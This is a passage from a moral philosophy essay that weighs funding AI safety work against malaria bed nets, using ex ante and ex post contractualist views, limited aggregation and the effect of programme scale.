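On Lazar's version of the ex post view, the helper compares harms before discounting them. This view meets every requirement except the one about long series. Enough headaches can outweigh a 1-in-100,000 risk of death to Xavier. But if a policy repeats the choice 100,000 times with different people, one death is expected, and anyone would have to put up with a headache to prevent one expected death. The people with headaches then have no claims, so the policy is wrong. Lazar thinks this would make much of ordinary life impermissible, including driving to the shop for popcorn. A defender might explain why a series of acts can be permissible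 when a single act with the same total risk is not, but Lazar considers this implausible.

He therefore combines the two views. In one example, terrorists are about to attack a subway station and an airport lounge, and each attack will kill 100 people on average. More people pass through the station, so each of them faces a smaller risk. The danger a rescuer must accept seems to depend on the 100 expected deaths, and hardly at all on how the risk is spread among the people at each site. Under his first combined principle, a person has a claim unless they would be required to bear their own risk to prevent the expected harms on the other side. The helper then satisfies the greatest total of claims.

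This deals with the long series but can be very wasteful. Suppose a person must accept an even chance of death to prevent 100 expected deaths, but not to prevent 99. Xavier then has a claim even when there are 99 expected deaths on the other side. The people on that side have no claims, because each of them faces only a tiny risk. The helper must therefore prevent half an expected death and allow 99.

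Lazar's final principle adds that a set of claims counts only if the relevant expected harms on the other side don't outweigh it. If no set counts, the helper does whatever produces the most expected well-being. Xavier's claim no longer counts, because the 99 deaths outweigh it, and the principle meets all four requirements.

It also implies that if one unknown person in a billion is certain to die, nobody has a claim, and the helper may let that person die to cure enough headaches. Many people will dislike this, but Lazar accepts it because he thinks claims depend on what the helper knows. In his example, he could probably prevent a murder by phoning the right person in Brazil, but he isn't failing in a duty of rescue, because he has no idea where the murder is taking place. The example is only partly convincing, because Lazar doesn't know how to prevent the murder, whereas a funder knows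 exactly what to fund and doesn't know only whom it would save.

Whether someone has a claim now also depends on how many people are at risk on the other side, which contradicts Francis's premise that numbers don't affect the strength or relevance of an individual claim.

Lazar's final principle clearly supports the AI grant over the net grant. Each net user stands to gain a 1-in-1,800 chance of survival. If they would have to give that up to prevent 8.3 expected deaths, as perhaps they would, they have no claims. If not, their claims add up to two expected lives. Nobody has to give up their own life to prevent two expected deaths, so the possible deaths from AI are relevant, and at 8.3 expected lives they outweigh the net users' claims. The people the AI grant would protect have no claims either, since anyone would have to give up a one-in-a-billion chance of survival to prevent two expected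 deaths. The funder therefore compares expected well-being and chooses the AI work, which offers 332 expected years of life against 120 for the nets.

In the earlier comparison with Mary, Lazar's riskless principle favoured the nets only because each chance of death was counted as a small, certain harm. His own treatment of risk reverses that result. It allows extra weight for people whose risks are concentrated, and a weight of more than about 2.8 to one would favour the nets, but Lazar would use such a preference only to break ties.

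### Horton's objection

Lazar and Francis both let enough trivial harms outweigh a death when nobody knows who the victim will be. Horton (2020) argues in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* that no view of this partly aggregative kind can be adequate. According to Francis, Horton finds it bizarre to put a known person's life ahead of any number of trivial harms and yet prevent trivial harms rather than a statistical death. He also thinks this approach doesn't robustly capture the intuition that deaths matter more than any number of trivial harms.

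Francis's own example is a choice between preventing the death of one Californian, whom a lottery will pick, and sparing everyone in Texas a migraine. If the migraines are together worse than one death, his view favours preventing the migraines, as does the standard ex ante view.

Horton also argues from repetition, and Wu's *Aggregation and Reductio* gives a simplified version. In it, you can cure a stranger's headache by snapping your fingers, with a one-in-a-zillion chance that someone else dies. It seems you should snap. But you should not snap if a single snap would cure a zillion headaches and kill one random person. Next, you walk down a corridor with a zillion buttons. Each button cures one headache and gives one other person a ticket in a lottery with a zillion tickets, one of which is fatal. Pressing any one button is like the first snap, but pressing them all amounts to the second.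 Unlike Dougherty's victims, the people given tickets gain nothing in return, so nobody can defend the presses as good for everyone concerned.

Wu replies that limited aggregation has the same trouble even when no risk is involved. Suppose it favours saving 40 arms over two lives on Monday, 1,600 fingers over 80 arms on Tuesday, and one life over 3,200 fingers on Wednesday. Someone who follows it each day saves one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers, but the opposite choices would have saved twice as many of each. Wu concludes that a defender of limited aggregation has to choose between judging each decision by the people it affects and judging the whole plan. Other moral views face similar conflicts. You may refuse to give up a zillionth of a dollar so that one stranger gains a dollar, but you may not refuse to give up a whole dollar so that a zillion strangers each gain a dollar.

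This shows that risk isn't the source of Horton's paradox, but defenders of limited aggregation still face a problem. They must either judge each decision separately, and so press every button and kill someone, or judge the whole plan, and so stop at some button that would have been right to press if it had been the only one. Wu leaves open which to choose.

Another response is to use different rules for different cases. Alec Walen argued in his 2020 article *Risks and Weak Aggregation* that different models of risk suit different types of cases. According to Francis, he distinguishes cases in which nobody can tell who will suffer the harm from cases in which only the helper can't tell. On such a view, we could judge a drive to the pharmacy by each person's prospects and a deadly lottery by what happens to its victims. Kowalczyk warns that such views may have the problems of both approaches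 and lack a unified rationale. The AI grant would be hard to classify, because the expected number of deaths without it is similar to the lottery's, but the chance that anyone dies for lack of it is as small as the chance that someone dies because of a short drive.

Francis answers Horton by defending the distinction between known and unknown victims. A person who is certain to die has a powerful complaint against being left to die, and no individual in the Californian lottery has one. He thinks people already make this distinction, and gives the screens on aeroplane seats as an example.

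By one estimate, air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015. In-flight entertainment systems make up between 0.003 and 0.01 per cent of the world economy. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, making these systems kills between 100 and 330 people a year. A film on a flight is trivial next to a death, but few people think it obvious that manufacturers must stop making the systems. Suppose instead that production leaked a chemical into the water that killed several known people with a rare allergy every year. Francis thinks the case for stopping would then be much stronger.

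The two versions differ in more than whether anyone knows the victims. In the allergy version, the cause of each death is plain, whereas nobody can trace a death from air pollution to a seat-back screen. Most passengers have also never heard the estimate, which Francis admits could be far off. If an airline announced that this year's films would kill 100 people, passengers might quickly stop tolerating them. Still, the example has some force, because people who know that ordinary manufacturing causes deaths rarely conclude that we must give up every trivial product.

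Francis concedes that some readers will still insist on preventing statistical deaths rather than any number of trivial harms, and he advises them to reject his premise about numbers. But he used the same premise to argue from a deadly lottery to a shared danger. Readers who reject it can still give lottery victims priority over people facing trivial harms, but they can no longer use Francis's argument for counting the AI claims against the nets.

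### A minute's comfort for a billion people

Suppose the funder can spend the $10,000 on the AI grant or on a small comfort for a billion people, worth as much to each of them as an extra minute of healthy life. The AI grant is worth about 1.3 seconds to someone with 40 years left. The comforts total about 1,900 years and the AI grant 332. The totals would be equal if about 175 million people received the comfort.

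On the ex ante view, an AI claim is less than 1/40 as strong as a claim to the comfort. With a relevance threshold of 1/20, the AI claims are therefore irrelevant, and the funder would have to choose the comfort even if only one person received it. That is absurd, since the AI grant saves 8.3 lives on average. The sacrifice test may avoid this result. It isn't obvious that you must accept even an extra one-in-a-billion risk of death to give a stranger one pleasant minute, and if you don't have to, the AI claims are relevant. The funder should then choose the comfort only if it reaches more than 175 million people.

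On the ex post view, the answer depends on whether the funder discounts claims for their improbability before or after comparing them. If everyone would die together, a funder who discounts first gets the ex ante results. A funder who compares first finds a minute's comfort irrelevant to a death, and must choose the AI grant however many people would enjoy the comfort. Under the same rule, Curran's flight path would have to be closed. A funder who compares claims separately in each possible state, as in Kowalczyk's formulation, ignores the comforts only in the one-in-a-billion case where the grant prevents a catastrophe. In all other cases the comforts count in full, and they again outweigh the grant if more than 175 million people would enjoy them.

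If each person's risk were independent, at least one death would be 99.98 per cent certain without the grant. Ranking people by outcome would then exclude the comforts. So an ex post theorist who discounts first lets the comforts count against averting a shared danger to all of humanity, but not against preventing about eight scattered deaths, even though the expected death toll is the same.

On Francis's view, the AI claims stay relevant because they involve a possible death, but each can exclude other claims only as a claim worth 1.3 seconds would. With a threshold of 1/20, each can exclude only comforts worth less than about a sixteenth of a second. All other claims count, and the side with the larger total takes priority.

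| View | Do the AI claims count? | Do the comforts count? | Recipients needed for the comfort to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante, threshold 1/20 | No | Yes | 1 |
| Ex ante, if the AI claims pass the sacrifice test | Yes | Yes | Over 175 million |
| Ex post, comparing before discounting | Yes | No | No number is enough |
| Ex post, state by state | Yes | In almost every state | Over 175 million |
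| Francis | Yes | Yes | Over 175 million |

Lazar's final principle also favours the comfort for a billion people. Each of them would have to give up a minute to prevent 8.3 expected deaths, and each person at risk from AI would presumably have to accept a one-in-a-billion risk so that a billion others could have the comfort. Nobody therefore has a claim, and the choice depends on expected well-being.

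Net users get more protection. A net is worth about 12 days to its average user. On Francis's view with a threshold of 1/20, any benefit worth less than about 15 hours is irrelevant when compared with that user's claim, so no number of one-minute comforts can outweigh the nets.

This produces a cycle. The AI grant beats the nets, the nets beat the comforts, and the comforts beat the AI grant. If all three are available, the net users' claims exclude the comforts from consideration, and the funder chooses the AI grant. If someone else has already paid for the nets, the comforts count again, and the funder must choose them over the AI grant. Whether the AI work gets the money therefore depends on whether the nets are available, even though the funder would not choose them.

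## One grant or the whole programme

So far each AI claim has been tiny because the funder makes only one $10,000 grant. A rich funder could make many such grants, and each would protect the same 8.3 billion people. Each person's gain from the AI work then depends on how much of the spending the funder considers at once.

### A large danger and a small reduction

In Curran's Catastrophic Risk, each person has a one-in-a-million chance of dying because of AI. Published estimates are thousands of times higher, so one could object that the claims look trivial because her example understates the danger. Curran replies that the strength of a claim depends on how far an act reduces the risk. A grant that lowers someone's risk of death from 4 per cent to 3.9999999 per cent reduces it by one in a billion, as does a grant that lowers it from 1 in a million to 0.999 in a million.

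She is right about a single grant. But she attributes the small risk reductions to our lack of control over the very far future. That explanation doesn't fit a danger to people alive now, which more money would reduce further.

The size of the danger then matters, because it limits how far any amount of spending can reduce each person's risk. In Curran's example, removing the whole danger would give each person only 1/556 of the risk reduction that a net gives its average user. If AI instead exposes each person to a 4 per cent risk of death, and safety work could remove a quarter of it, a complete programme would lower each person's risk by 1 percentage point, 18 times the reduction from a net.

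Rethink Priorities concedes that AI work would win if the danger and "the difference you can make" were both large enough, and if the danger came soon enough to affect people now alive. It doubts that most people's estimates are high enough. It does not say whether "you" are someone with $10,000, a foundation or a government. The effort it has in mind would remove a ten-thousandth of the existing risk, which is a reduction of 1 in 250,000 if that risk is 4 per cent. At the running example's rate, that reduction would cost $40 million.

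### From $10,000 to a billion

A billion dollars pays for 100,000 of the $10,000 grants. Suppose that every grant does as much good as the first. The rest is arithmetic on the stylised figures:

- AI work: 100,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 1/10,000 off everyone's risk, which saves 830,000 lives in expectation
- nets: 100,000 × 3,600 = 360 million users, each still with 1/1,800 off their risk, which saves 200,000 lives in expectation

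The AI work still leads by about four to one in expected lives saved. But extra money for nets protects more people, while extra money for AI work further reduces the risk to the same people, so only the individual claims to AI work get stronger.

| Sum spent | Cut in everyone's risk from AI work | AI claim as a fraction of the average net claim | Expected lives saved: AI work against nets |
|---|---|---|---|
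| $10,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1/556,000 | 8.3 against 2 |
| $1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1/5,560 | 830 against 200 |
| $100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1/56 | 83,000 against 20,000 |
| $278 million | 1 in 36,000 | 1/20 | 231,000 against 56,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1/5.6, or 18% | 830,000 against 200,000 |

At a billion dollars, an AI claim is 18 per cent as strong as a net claim, while a lost leg is 10 per cent as strong as a death on the invented figures used earlier. Anyone who counts the leg should therefore count the AI claim, if chances of death work like harms that are sure to happen. Kamm, who excludes even paraplegia, presumably wouldn't count it. Rethink Priorities thinks that a 1 per cent risk probably doesn't count against a 50 per cent risk but that a 49 per cent risk may, so its position is compatible with either counting or excluding the AI claim.

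The sacrifice test also becomes easier to pass. A 1-in-10,000 risk is roughly that of 1,000 car journeys, so it is much less clear that a person has to give up a safety gain of that size for a net user's sake than that they have to give up a one-in-a-billion gain.

With a threshold of 1/20, the ex ante view therefore favours AI work if the whole $1 billion is assessed together, but nets if each $10,000 is assessed separately. If 100,000 funders with $10,000 each follow the view, they save 200,000 lives, whereas a single funder with all their money would save 830,000.

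Considering the whole budget doesn't fully remove the conflict, because spending the last $10,000 on nets and the rest on AI work is also a way to spend the whole budget. In a direct comparison, this beats spending everything on AI work, since 3,600 people each gain 1 in 1,800 and everyone else loses one in a billion. Moving the next $10,000 to nets is an improvement for the same reason, and so is each later move until nets receive the whole billion. But spending everything on AI work beats spending everything on nets, so the comparisons form a cycle of 100,001 options. Voorhoeve's rule would presumably end the cycle in favour of AI work, because it gives priority to the strongest claims anywhere in the choice, and each person has as much as 1 in 10,000 at stake. To follow the rule, the funder must then refuse to treat the last $10,000 as a separate decision.

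### When later grants do less

The hundred-thousandth grant will probably do less good than the first, because funders tend to pay for the most promising work first. But it could do more if some projects are useless below a certain size. The table shows how much difference this makes.

| Average effect of a grant, compared with the first | Cut in everyone's risk for $1 billion | AI claim as a fraction of the average net claim | Expected lives saved by AI work |
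|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as large | 1 in 5,000 | 36% | 1,660,000 |
| The same | 1 in 10,000 | 18% | 830,000 |
| Half | 1 in 20,000 | 9% | 415,000 |
| A quarter | 1 in 40,000 | 4.5% | 207,500 |
| A tenth | 1 in 100,000 | 1.8% | 83,000 |

The nets save 200,000 lives if they too keep working as well as the first ones. They may not, because a billion dollars is more than three times GiveWell's largest grant and the later nets would go to places with less malaria. So a threshold of 1/20 changes the decision only in the fourth row, where the AI work saves slightly more lives but its claims are just too weak to count.

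Nets for 360 million people reach 4.3 per cent of the world's population. If AI work protects everyone equally, it saves more lives than the nets only if each person gains more than 4.3 per cent of what a net user gains. Once the nets reach over 5 per cent of the population, at a cost of about $1.15 billion, any such AI programme that saves more lives passes a threshold of 1/20, whatever the returns on AI work.

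The result makes the ex ante view less distinctive. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes a dilemma for contractualists. If they consider actual outcomes, they can hardly justify the risks that most public policy creates, but if they consider only expected outcomes, it is unclear how their advice differs from aggregative cost-benefit analysis. The ex ante view's advice clearly does differ for a $10,000 grant, but for sums above a billion dollars it would hardly ever disagree with full aggregation about these two causes.

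That conclusion assumes every net user gains equally. A young child in Ituri gains 1 in 120, and the AI claim is only 1.2 per cent as strong as that child's, even when the funder spends a billion dollars. If the AI claims have to be relevant to the strongest competing claim, they pass a threshold of 1/20 only when the programme costs at least about $4.2 billion.

A larger budget also doesn't help AI work on the ex post view, if the funder discounts claims before comparing them. A billion dollars' worth of nets would save close to 200,000 people, whose claims have almost their full strength, while each AI claim has 1/10,000 of its full strength. Even a complete programme that removed one percentage point of risk would raise that only to 1/100. On Francis's view, AI work wins at every scale as long as it has the larger total. The ex ante view is the only one on which the answer differs between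 one grant and the whole programme.

### Judging principles instead of grants

Scanlon's contractualism assesses principles rather than individual acts, because principles are what people may reject. Suikkanen therefore treats the ex ante and ex post views as two ways of judging principles.

If 100,000 funders follow the principle that anyone with $10,000 to donate should fund AI safety work rather than nets, the AI safety work reduces each person's risk by 1 in 10,000, and each would-be net user forgoes a reduction of 1 in 1,800. A contractualist who accepts limited aggregation can then count the claims to AI safety work as relevant and choose it over nets, even when deciding on a single $10,000 grant.

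It is hard to say how many grants the principle covers. "All donors this century" covers millions, while "this foundation's grants this spring" might cover only 50, which would leave the AI claims irrelevant. Scanlon can fairly insist that a principle shouldn't name particular funders or seasons. But general wording doesn't settle how many people will have $10,000 to give, and whether the AI claims are relevant depends on that number.

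Judging a principle as if everyone accepted it also raises what philosophers call the ideal world problem. A principle that is excellent when everyone follows it can be disastrous when few do. Suppose AI safety work achieves nothing until 50,000 funders join in. A lone funder who follows the principle wastes $10,000 that would have saved two people if spent on bed nets. Some contractualists respond by judging individual acts instead, but then each person's claim again rests on a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk.

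Funders could also agree on a different principle, such as buying nets until everyone at high risk of malaria has one and spending the rest on AI work. The need for nets is finite, so with enough donations the two causes would stop competing. This only partly answers the worry that nobody would work on large shared problems if everyone put the strongest claims first, because there will always be another patient like Mary whose treatment is very expensive.

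### Curran's volcano and her lotteries

Curran needs something similar to defend her own view against a case about a volcano. In Natural Disaster, there is a 0.05 per cent chance that an eruption will kill all 10 million residents of a city. An engineering project would remove that risk, but the money could instead save Donald, a patient who will otherwise die. The project saves 5,000 lives in expectation. But it reduces each resident's risk of death by only 1 in 2,000, slightly less than a net user's reduction, and the residents live or die together. Both versions of contractualism that she considers therefore favour Donald. Curran agrees that this is hard to accept, since governments seem obliged to deal with such dangers.

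Her solution is to justify a whole programme of projects. She compares one project to a lottery ticket. You can save one life or take a ticket that will probably lose but will save 100,000 people if it wins. In her Grand Lottery, you choose between saving a number of people and taking one ticket in each of the same number of separate lotteries. If each lottery has 1,000 tickets, taking 3,000 tickets instead of saving 3,000 people gives you a 95 per cent chance of winning at least once. You can then tell the 3,000 that you almost certainly saved far more people.

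Curran doubts that this works for catastrophic risks, because each project changes the probabilities so little that a programme would need an impossibly large number of projects. AI safety programmes face a more basic obstacle, because a programme can't be more likely to prevent a catastrophe than the catastrophe is to happen. If the chance of catastrophe is 4 per cent and safety work can remove a quarter of it, even the largest programme has a 99 per cent chance of saving nobody. Volcano programmes don't face this limit, because there are many volcanoes and some will erupt.

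She acknowledges that her solution works only when the programme is almost certain to save someone, though a 70 per cent chance also seems worth paying for. She suggests that a contractualist could address this by allowing limited aggregation, so that claims discounted by 30 per cent can still add up.

Judging whole programmes can also let useless projects through. Suppose a foundation adds a pointless $10,000 project to a billion dollars' worth of nets. The package still passes because it will save about 200,000 people, although spending the same $10,000 on nets would have saved two more. An AI grant could pass the ex ante view in the same way. Someone would have to examine the grant separately to notice, which the move to programmes was meant to avoid.

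### Taking the programme apart

Curran notes that on the ex post view, a group of acts can have a different moral status from each act in it. Philosophers usually count this against the view, and she cites Caspar Hare. In *Should we wish well to all?* (2016), Hare argues that it is fine to act in one individual's expected interests, and that many dealings with individuals may together make up a dealing with a group. He concludes that you should do whatever is best in expectation for everybody, even where ex post egalitarians would object.

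Hare's argument builds a group out of separate people, and it applies when the same option is best for each of them. It doesn't apply to the two grants, because a net user does better with a net. But his starting point still raises a problem for the ex ante view. If buying nets is right for each of 100,000 grants that together make up the billion, one would expect it to be right for the billion too, but with a threshold of 1/20 it isn't. Defenders of the ex ante view who accept limited aggregation therefore can't complain that only their opponents reach conflicting verdicts on the parts and the whole. Their own view has a counterpart to Steuwer's case of the polluted water, in which a state is not permitted to do what each of its counties may do.

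Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view with a decomposition test. Roughly, a procedure is justified only if the helper can justify each step to everyone at the time of taking it. A lottery that picks one person to be sacrificed for the benefit of many fails this test. It may improve everyone's prospects before the draw, but afterwards the loser faces certain death and can object to the next step.

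If each $10,000 counts as a step, the test rules out the AI programme, because no step is justifiable on the ex ante view. But the reason for the test doesn't apply here. In the sacrificial lottery, the draw reveals a victim whose claim then becomes much stronger, whereas between the first AI grant and the last, nobody learns anything new about who will die. The result also depends on how the payments are divided, since a funder who pays the billion in one transfer takes only one step. And the test can forbid a procedure that improves everyone's prospects, which loses part of the ex ante view's appeal.

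### Many drops of water

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines many wounded men lying thirsty in the desert and an equal number of people who each have a pint of water. These people can pour their pints into a cart, which will divide the water equally among the men. Each pint gives each man perhaps one extra drop. Parfit thinks it would be a mistake to ignore such effects just because they are small, since together they relieve a great deal of suffering.

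A change to the case makes it a test of limited aggregation. Suppose there are 1,000 donors and 1,000 men, each donor could instead hand a pint directly to a different man, and sending water by the cart quadruples the amount the men receive. If each donor compares claims for one pint at a time, one man's claim to a whole pint excludes the other men's claims to four thousandths of a pint each. Every donor therefore hands over the pint directly, and every man drinks one pint instead of the four he would have drunk if all the donors had used the cart.

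So judging each gift separately can leave everyone worse off. This is a serious problem for anyone who holds the ex ante view because it respects each person's prospects, since every man's prospects are better with the cart. The separateness of persons doesn't support ignoring the drops either. Each man drinks the total of his drops from the 1,000 pints. Similarly, a person who gains one part in a billion from each of 100,000 grants ends up with a gain of 1 in 10,000. Adding up those gains doesn't combine benefits across different lives.

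This seems the best reason to consider the programme as a whole, at least when one funder controls it. But the two grants differ from the water case because the 360 million people who would get nets lose by the switch to AI work, while everyone else gains. Considering the whole programme shows how strong each person's AI claim is. To override the net users' claims, the funder still has to add the AI claims up across people, and limited aggregation must permit that.

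### When nobody else will pay

A funder with only $10,000 doesn't control a programme. If no one else funds AI safety, that funder can truthfully tell a net user only that the money made everyone safer by one part in a billion. The funder can't appeal to what 100,000 funders could have done together, because they didn't do it. On the ex ante view, the lone funder should buy nets.

Giving every year doesn't change this. Forty yearly grants lower everyone's risk by 1 in 25 million, about 1/13,900 of what a net does.

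Suppose instead that other funders have already committed a billion dollars to AI work, which gives everyone a gain of 1 in 10,000. They will go ahead with or without the small funder, so its extra $10,000 still adds a gain of only 1 in a billion, even if it can claim to be taking part in the larger programme. Parfit warned against claiming a share of what a group achieves when it would achieve the same without you. In his example, four people can raise a lift and save 100 trapped miners, so each person's share is 25 lives. But if someone else will take your place and you could save ten other people on your own, you should save the ten.

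Parfit's warning is about double counting. It doesn't favour the nets under full aggregation, because at the constant rate the extra $10,000 saves another 8.3 lives in expectation that nobody else would have saved. The warning only means that the small funder can't use the strength of the whole programme's claims to make a one-in-a-billion claim relevant.

A binding agreement among donors could make the AI claims relevant. If about 27,800 donors with $10,000 each promise to give to AI work only if all the others do, each helps to decide where $278 million goes, and the AI claims just reach a threshold of 1/20. The agreement changes what the donors can bring about, unlike a decision to describe the same spending as one act or as many. It is still odd that a contract among donors should decide whether billions of people have claims that count. Governments routinely make such arrangements when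 they collect taxes.

### Spending that makes every payer safer

Public spending has a justification that a private grant usually lacks, because the people who pay can also be the people who gain. Shulman and Thornley propose that the United States spend up to $400 billion over ten years on measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They assume that this would lower the probability of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five people in nine, so each American's risk of death would fall by at least 5/9 of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 1,800. This is the same as an average net user's gain in the running example.

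Shulman and Thornley then value the gain as American agencies value road safety, by what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. At the lowest official figure, $7 million per expected life saved, and with a discount of 7 per cent a year for the delay, the gain is worth $646 billion. About 80 per cent of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today. Across 330 million people, the cost is about $1,200 per person and the benefit to people now alive is about $1,570 per person. Their best guess is a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which makes the benefit five times as large.

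The assumed reduction is a judgement, which they defend as plausible but don't support with data. They also don't say how much of it would come from AI work, for which they budget up to $10 billion. If spending the full $10 billion on AI work lowered the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, $10,000 would lower it by one in a billion, roughly as in the running example.

If the government divides the cost so that nobody pays more than their own added safety is worth to them, everyone's prospects improve. On the ex ante view, nobody then has a claim against the spending, at least if the taxpayers' only alternative is to keep the money. The view doesn't need a relevance threshold either, because each person's gain has to outweigh only their own payment. This holds for a single grant as well as for the whole programme. If all 8.3 billion people shared the cost of the $10,000 AI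 grant, each would pay about a millionth of a dollar to reduce their risk of death by one in a billion. At that price, removing a 1-in-1,000 risk of death would cost $1.20.

The argument also extends to countries acting together. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that split the cost.

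None of this removes the claim of someone who loses a net. Taxpayers who fund AI safety work are better off than if they had kept their money. Someone who would have received a net is better off than if nobody had spent anything, but worse off than with the net. Even the billion-dollar programme reduces that person's risk by 1 in 10,000, whereas a net would reduce it by 1 in 1,800. Claims depend on the available options, so that person has a claim once nets are an option.

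Cost-benefit analysis based on what people will pay also gives little weight to this claim. A family that can't afford a $6 net can offer very little for its own safety, however much it needs the net. A programme that passes the test may not save more lives per dollar than nets. If a catastrophe kills 5 billion people, Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion of measures save 5 to 25 million lives in expectation, at $16,000 to $80,000 each. Nets save a life for about $5,000, though nobody could spend $400 billion on them.

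The taxpayers can reply that people may spend their own money on their own safety. Someone who buys a smoke alarm doesn't wrong the family that could have had two nets for the same price, and a country's citizens may be entitled to do the same collectively. But a philanthropic funder is choosing between other people, as the manager of the health budget was, so it can't appeal to a permission to favour its own interests.

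A government could meet the net users' complaint by paying for the nets too, since a billion dollars is 0.25% of the $400 billion. But the funder with only $10,000 has to turn one group down.
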